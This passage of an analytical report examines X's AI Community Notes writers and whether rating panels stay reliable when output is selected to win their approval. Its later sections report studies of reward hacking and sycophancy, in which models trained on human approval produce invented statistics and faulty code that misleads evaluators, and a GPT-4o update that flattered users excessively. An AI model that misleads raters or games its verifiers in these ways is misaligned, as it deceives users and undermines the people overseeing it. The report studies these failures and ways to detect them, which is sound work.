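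After admission, X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit per day. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes

The main version of the hit rate covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a writer doesn't lose quota because too few people rated its notes. If X shows 15 of 100 notes and rejects 5, the hit rate is (15 − 5) / 100, or 10%.

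| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling an AI writer's hit rate from 10% to 20% raises its daily note limit tenfold. New AI writers can write ten notes a day, but the limit drops to two if eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are rejections. Human writers have no such quota. X shows 10.4% of their notes and rejects 9.0%. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day.

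The Community Writer therefore has to predict which notes raters will approve. It works in six steps:

1. It collects posts from four feeds. A post can enter the largest feed after one indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether it is true, and moves to smaller feeds as more users request a note. The largest feed averages 24,389 posts a day and the smallest 428. Half the posts in the smallest feed are at least ten hours old when they appear there, compared with about three hours in the largest.
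2. A model predicts which posts will end up with a shown note, using their text, views and reposts and the author's history. It drops most posts in the largest feed, including many that too few people will see for a note to collect ten ratings.
3. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post. Each can draft up to three notes, or decline to write one. The small model from the admission test picks the better drafts.
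4. Filters check the drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that X showed and 100 that raters had turned against. For posts with images or video, a third compares them with screenshots of the cited sources.
5. Once a submitted note has three ratings, a deletion model checks it every minute. It counts the ratings and the reasons for them, grouped by the raters' viewpoint, and deletes notes that are unlikely to be shown.
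6. If a note is still undecided after one hour or three hours, the system may propose a substantially different version.

Over four weeks in June 2026, this left very few of the posts in the largest feed with a visible note:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the largest feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the post-selection model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
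| Had a note shown to the public | 946 |

The deletion model is a form of early stopping, and it can make mistakes when a note has few ratings. If 70% of all raters would approve a note, the first three independent raters would all reject it 2.7% of the time. To reduce this risk, the system deletes a note after three or four ratings only when the model's confidence is high. Deleted notes still count against the writer's hit rate, so submitting hundreds of notes and withdrawing the failures would not improve that rate.

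### More notes per rating

Miller and colleagues measured the results from 2 to 29 June 2026.

| Share of the total | Community Writer | All other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% | 59% |
| Ratings received | 22% | 78% |
| Notes shown | 52% | 48% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% | 45% |

The Community Writer had 3.8 times as many notes shown per rating received as everyone else combined. Its notes were 1.6 times as likely to be shown, but most of the difference came from each note receiving only about 40% as many ratings.

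Early deletion accounts for some of that saving. But volunteers also keep rating notes on popular posts long after the tenth rating, so a low count may mean only that fewer people saw the note. In Li and Bakker's data, human notes collected 110 ratings on average, far more than they needed for a verdict. The figure of 3.8 therefore probably overstates how much volunteer effort the Community Writer saves.

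The pattern was similar across all AI writers in Purnell's data from earlier months. X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. AI-written notes received 304 ratings for every one shown, compared with 908 for human-written notes.

People and AI systems had different tasks in all of these comparisons. AI writers can only write notes on posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. Many human notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly don't cover. About 18% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and the interface does not let AI writers submit such notes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the cost of AI writers or the feeds they used, and they plan a forum for direct comparisons.

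They describe the AI notes as an addition to what people write. In September 2026, X showed 86% more notes per day than just before the first AI writer arrived a year earlier. But AI notes may have displaced some human ones. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of shown notes, all other writers produced 48% of 186, or 89 notes for every 100 that people alone had produced before. In that case, people had at least a tenth fewer notes shown than before.

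This estimate is rough because it combines June's shares with September's total. Purnell found no clear fall in the number of notes people wrote up to March 2026. But in June, 42% of posts with a shown note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of them would presumably have written a note if the AI system had not.

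### Have AI writers overloaded the raters?

Raters had fallen behind before AI writers arrived, and the available figures do not show that AI notes made the delay worse. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI notes took about as long as human notes to reach a verdict, with a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes. By early 2026, the monthly median for both had fallen to about five hours, according to Purnell. But AI notes received only 5% of all ratings in those months, so they tested raters' capacity only lightly.

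There were also enough ratings in total. Volunteers gave 33.6 million ratings to 423,915 notes, or about 79 per note, which would have been enough to give eight times as many notes ten ratings each. Yet in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. The formula for coverage assumes that an organiser can assign ratings where they are needed, but volunteers on X choose what to rate, and they tend to choose notes on widely seen posts.

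Disagreement blocks many other notes. Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes in Purnell's data, 7,040 lacked ratings. A filter had stopped the other 15,459 because their support came mainly from one side, so more ratings from that side would not help them.

Purnell estimates that X would show 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected notes if they received enough ratings. This is almost certainly too high, because it applies the 88.8% success rate among notes that X either showed or rejected and ignores those that the polarisation filter stopped. When these are included, X showed 5,673 of the 21,850 AI notes with enough ratings, or 26%. At that rate, X would show about 1,800 of the neglected notes.

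Deleting failing notes before raters can reject them, as the Community Writer does, also raises this success rate. The rate is therefore a poor basis for Purnell's proposal to send raters first to notes by writers with high success rates. That plan would get more notes shown per rating, but new writers and writers on divisive subjects would wait longer for ratings.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

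Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write notes, and it skipped 36% of the posts it retrieved. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the reverse of Purnell's finding. Timing explains at least part of the gap. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, so the penalty for few ratings hurt AI notes more.

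Individual ratings were higher for AI notes than for human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 among raters in the political centre and on the left, but only about 0.01 among raters on the right. Since a note's score depends on approval from both sides, the AI writer's small advantage on the right limits how much it gains from higher ratings in the centre and on the left.

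The AI notes' advantage also looks small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. For a fairer comparison of scores, Li and Bakker reran X's algorithm using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have been shown, but that difference could be due to chance.

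This is the best controlled of the comparisons, and it supports a modest preference for one particular AI writer. However, X labels AI-written notes, and raters may trust or distrust them for that reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Raters' reasons suggest that AI notes gain more from tone and sources than from accuracy. On matched posts, Li and Bakker found that raters who approved of a note praised its sources more often when an AI system had written it (58.2% versus 51.2%). Raters who had objections called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% versus 22.3%), but called the two incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes).

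Purnell's larger data set gives a similar result. About 10 of every 100 ratings of AI notes marked the note as incorrect, compared with 11 for human notes. These figures record what raters believed, and a rater who believes a note's false claim will not report it as a mistake.

The most common objection to AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a meme character but didn't account for the post being a joke. Accurate notes like this can still waste raters' time. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that called an AI note unnecessary.

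Audits by outsiders measure different things and cover narrow subjects:

| Audit | Notes or posts examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Study in the medical journal *JAMA*, 2024 | Notes about COVID-19 vaccines | 97% entirely accurate |
| Indicator | Notes on posts from US Election Day 2024 | 29% of checkable posts had a shown note |
| Columbia Journalism Review | AI-written notes | Numerous notes wrong or lacking crucial context |

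The *JAMA* result, which Miller and colleagues cite, is strong evidence for the notes it covers. But medical claims usually have authoritative sources, and the study predates the AI writers, so it provides little evidence about AI notes on breaking news.

Indicator's audit tested whether notes reached the right posts. Of the more than 480 proposed notes in its sample, X showed 24. Only 67% of those 24 were on posts that made a checkable claim, so about eight were not. The percentage is imprecise because X showed so few notes, and the sample came from election day, an especially hard case for a system that needs raters to agree.

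The Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes written as if Donald Trump were not serving a second term. One dated an incident to September 2025 and said it happened after his presidency ended. Raters kept these notes from being shown, as the 2025 proposal relied on them to do. But many people can spot a mistake about who is president, and the examples do not show how often raters catch less obvious errors, such as a misread court ruling or a misquoted statistic.

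In a better test, specialists would check a random sample of notes shown to users, some written by AI systems and some by people, without knowing who wrote each one. The sample should include notes on divisive subjects and notes written in the first hours of a news story, when reliable sources are scarce.

### What the filters keep from raters

People still decide which submitted notes X shows, but models first filter the Community Writer's drafts. On the largest feed, 88% of posts with a draft had no note submitted. These filters can spare raters many poor notes, but they were trained on past ratings and outcomes. If raters used to reject accurate notes on some subject, a filter that predicts their ratings will drop similar notes before anyone sees them.

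Part of the loss is measurable, because people also write notes without going through the filters. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human-written note, and the post-selection model reduced this to 55.8%. The model therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that deserved a note by the raters' standard. People had still written notes on these posts, which limits the harm as long as enough of them keep writing.

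The quotas also discourage work on divisive topics. A writer that covers vaccines or elections will usually find it harder to win approval from both sides than one that corrects miscaptioned animal videos, so its hit rate and daily limit will be lower. DiResta had this difficulty with her election writer, and she also found that many websites block automated visitors. If the office that counted the votes explains an incident on a page the program cannot open, the program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation.

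Relying on one dominant writer also makes mistakes more alike across notes. Hundreds of volunteers have different blind spots, but a flaw in the Community Writer's search or filters can affect thousands of notes at once. The Oversight Board fears that AI writers trained on similar data will crowd out minority perspectives, and that someone could tune one to favour a political narrative while sounding neutral. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to admit AI writers. Its contributors may use AI to help draft a note, but a person must submit the note and counts as its author.

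A small random sample of rejected drafts would show what the filters discard. If the Community Writer submitted one in a hundred rejected drafts from the largest feed, raters would see about 680 more notes in four weeks, in addition to the roughly 9,000 they already receive from that feed. Specialists could also check the sample for accuracy, which would reveal accurate notes that raters turn down.

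## Do panels stay reliable when output is selected to win their approval?

Panels catch a smaller share of errors when output is selected for their approval, because the errors that remain are the ones raters tend to miss. Selection happens when a writer resubmits a rejected claim, when a filter passes on only the drafts with high predicted ratings, and when a developer trains a model on past ratings. The output as a whole may still become more accurate.

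### How many approved items are false?

A panel's error rate is the share of all items that it judges wrongly. People who see only the approved items need to know what share of those is false, which also depends on what was submitted. Nine independent raters with p = 0.7, deciding by majority, approve 90.1% of true items and 9.9% of false ones. For every 1,000 submissions, this gives:

| False submissions | Items approved | False items approved | False share of approved items |
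|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 821 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 49 | 9.9% |
| 90% | 179 | 89 | 49.7% |

The panel is equally accurate in all three rows, but if a cheap text generator raises the share of false submissions from 10% to 50%, readers will find eight times as many errors among approved items.

### Resubmitting until the panel approves

A false claim passes this panel 9.9% of the time. If its author rewords it and submits it to ten independent panels, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.901¹⁰, or about 65%. Rewording takes an AI system almost no compute, but each attempt uses nine ratings.

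In practice, attempts are not fully independent. A false claim that most people recognize as false will keep failing, while one that fools most people will probably pass the first time. Resubmission helps most when some wordings are more convincing than others.

It also changes which questions end up with an approved answer. Iyengar gives a formula for a system that drafts up to N answers to a question and submits one that a verifier has accepted. The chance that the submitted answer is right is

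(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a draft, and a is the chance that a draft is both right and accepted. More drafts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but the chance of a right answer can never exceed a/s.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its drafts are right 90% of the time on 500 easy questions and 10% of the time on 500 hard ones. With one draft per question, the panel of nine approves 500 answers, 49 of them false. If the model keeps drafting until the panel approves, all 1,000 questions get an approved answer, but 254 of those answers are false. The false share of approved answers rises from 10% to 25% because the hard questions that previously had no approved answer now have one, and about half of those answers are wrong.

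Limiting submissions, as X does with its quotas for AI note writers, reduces the problem. With two attempts instead of ten, the false claim passes 19% of the time, but an honest writer also has fewer chances to correct a badly worded true claim. The organiser can instead add a resubmitted claim's earlier votes to its new ones and require a majority of the total. This reduces the false claim's chance of passing over ten attempts from 65% to about 11%, but only if the organiser recognises the reworded claim as the same one.

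The organiser can also require more than five approvals out of nine:

| Approvals required | True items rejected | False items approved at the first attempt | False items approved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 6 | 27% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 7 | 54% | 0.4% | 4% |

Requiring seven approvals nearly stops repeated submission from working, but it rejects more than half of the true items. Iyengar found a similar drawback when an AI rater checked software fixes written by an AI agent. When the agent had only one attempt per problem, a moderately strict threshold lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the rater rejected correct fixes.

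Raising the threshold does not help a panel tell a falsehood that 70% of raters believe from a true claim that 70% believe, because both pass equally often at every threshold.

### What training on ratings rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so this training rewards correctness only as far as it affects the ratings.

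A simplified example shows how training on panel approval can make a model more accurate and its mistakes harder to catch. Suppose half of a model's claims are true, 47.5% are plainly false, and 2.5% are false but persuasive. Each rater approves a claim with probability 0.7 if it is true or persuasive, and 0.3 if it is plainly false. After each round, training makes the model produce the three kinds of claim in the same proportions as those a panel of nine approved.

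| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50.0% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Plainly false claims | 47.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| Persuasive false claims | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| False claims that the panel rejects | 86% | 64% | 25% |

The model has improved a great deal, and the raters are as careful as before. But four-fifths of the remaining false claims are now ones that most raters believe. Because the raters make mistakes on the same claims, a larger panel would catch even fewer of them.

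The harm from selecting output for approval depends on whether the model can win approval more easily by being right or by being persuasive. Here both work equally well, and true claims prevail because the model started with far more of them than persuasive falsehoods. If the model had no way of finding the right answer, it could only learn to be persuasive.

Sharma and colleagues found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training for such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness (summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly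 powerful."

A panel of strangers has some protection against output selected to win approval, because flattering one user doesn't sway the other raters. The panel loses this protection when the model repeats something most people already believe.

### An experiment on misleading raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks:

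- **Reading.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Each of 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each of ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could run tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model based on earlier human judgements of answers to reading questions. The other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program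 on average.

People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

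The models' correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a different mix of questions.

Wen and colleagues did not test panels, but the jury theorem allows a rough estimate. If five raters made independent mistakes at these rates, their majority would have approved 33% of the wrong reading answers before training with the specific reward and 77% afterwards. For programs, the share would have risen from 16% to 46%. After training, a majority vote on the reading task would have approved more wrong answers than a single rater would.

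The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes for reading questions as before and spending slightly longer on its programs. But the trained model's responses contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's tests.

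When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead of human approval, its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports the view that the approval reward caused the problem.

### How well does the result hold up?

The strongest challenge to the experiment concerns the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither the model nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answers. During training, the program cut each story to a few hundred words, leaving 86–88% of questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

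Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training but accuracy did not. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

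According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited information deliberately, because people who supervise AI systems often can't read everything either. That fairly describes many rating tasks, but the design narrows the finding to cases where the model cannot find the correct answer or the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues argue that a competent developer would try to avoid both situations.

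They did not repeat the human part of the study, so their rerun does not settle whether people would still be misled. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly may still give more convincing wrong answers than before to the other 28%, as in the example with three kinds of claim. They also did not rerun the version with the specific reward model or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

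I think the experiment is good evidence that a model trained to sound right can mislead people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but they attribute it to developers optimising for feedback from users, which differs from feedback from hired raters.

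More recent work with automatic tests suggests that errors can become harder to catch even when models aren't trained against the verifier. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a more thorough set as the reference. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Wrong programs by stronger models probably contain rarer bugs, so this is not evidence of persuasion. Still, an error rate measured on one model's output may be far too low for the next model's.

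### Training on community feedback

Li and colleagues proposed a version of this training, *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, for Community Notes. A reward model predicts how different kinds of raters would rate a draft note. The system combines the predictions into the note's expected bridging score, and training rewards the writing model for a high score.

The model is meant to learn from a large, politically varied community instead of a small group of hired raters. A note that pleases only one side earns little reward. Li and colleagues hope the notes will be accurate and unbiased as well as widely accepted, and that AI writers will adapt to feedback more consistently than people do.

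Their warning about polished but wrong notes applies especially to this training. They call the risk that arises if ratings do not track accuracy perfectly "helpfulness hacking". Models that get better at research may also be able to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

Bridging can even reward leaving out an accurate correction. Suppose one note says that a politician's figure is false, and 95% of raters on the left and 45% on the right approve. Another note only explains how such figures are calculated, and 75% of each side approve. In the simplified version of X's algorithm, where the score is the average of the two approval rates minus 0.5, the first note scores 0.20 and the second 0.25. Training would favour the second note, although it does not say that the figure is false. Li and colleagues similarly warn that notes may converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style, and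 suggest also rewarding models for trying new approaches.

X's Community Writer already uses a related form of training, with one of its two drafting models trained on what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026, 29% of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for notes by the contributors X designates as top writers. Miller and colleagues rightly present this as a better use of volunteers' time, but approval cannot show whether the notes also became more accurate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) likewise judges notes by their helpfulness score and the time they take to reach a verdict.

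The method has also spread beyond Community Notes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training a model on signals from citations. Citations show which papers other researchers use, but a widely cited paper can still be wrong.

### Which checks can detect the drift?

Developers could check the evidence behind approved items, bring in new raters, or compare verdicts with reference answers. These checks differ in how well they reveal errors that the original raters missed.

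Evidence checks can find problems that raters overlook. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to check 634 health-related Community Notes against their sources. Volunteers had rated all of these notes helpful. The sources were relevant for 89.3% of the notes, but only 75.2% of all the notes had relevant sources and represented them correctly. Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that had relevant sources but were judged to misrepresent them, and found unsupported claims, misread sources, and conclusions that went too far.

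Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Their data show that approved notes often have weak evidence, but they did not vary the writing style, so fluency may not be the reason. Some voters may have approved a note without opening the link because they already knew it was true. The check also measures only whether a note matches its source, so a model trained to pass it could learn to find unreliable pages that support its notes.

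New raters may not help if they have the same weaknesses as the old ones. The trained models in Wen and colleagues' study misled evaluators who had not supplied the training ratings. New raters are more likely to notice output drifting from accuracy towards approval if they have more time, better sources or specialist knowledge. Developers doing spot checks can be fooled too.

Reference answers are the most reliable of these checks, and they revealed the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment. An organiser could have specialists check a random sample of approved items at regular intervals. In a sample of 400, they would find about 20 false items if 5% of approved items were false and about 40 if that share had doubled, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

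The test items must come from the current model. In the example with three kinds of claim, after two rounds of training the panel still rejects 90% of plainly false claims but only 25% of the false claims the model now produces. Hiding old, obvious errors among the items would therefore fail to reveal the decline. The organiser should also keep the audit results out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors as well.

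Iyengar tested this kind of remeasurement with AI raters and automatic tests. The method used a small set of answers known to be right or wrong to estimate the verifier's mistakes, then chose how many answers to draft and how strictly to check them. On new tasks, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

Reading a model's internal activity for signs that its output is wrong has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a method that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

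None of these experiments trained an AI on a human panel's ratings over several rounds while specialists checked a sample of the items the panel approved. Community Notes would suit such a study because X publishes the notes and ratings, and its AI writers already learn from them.
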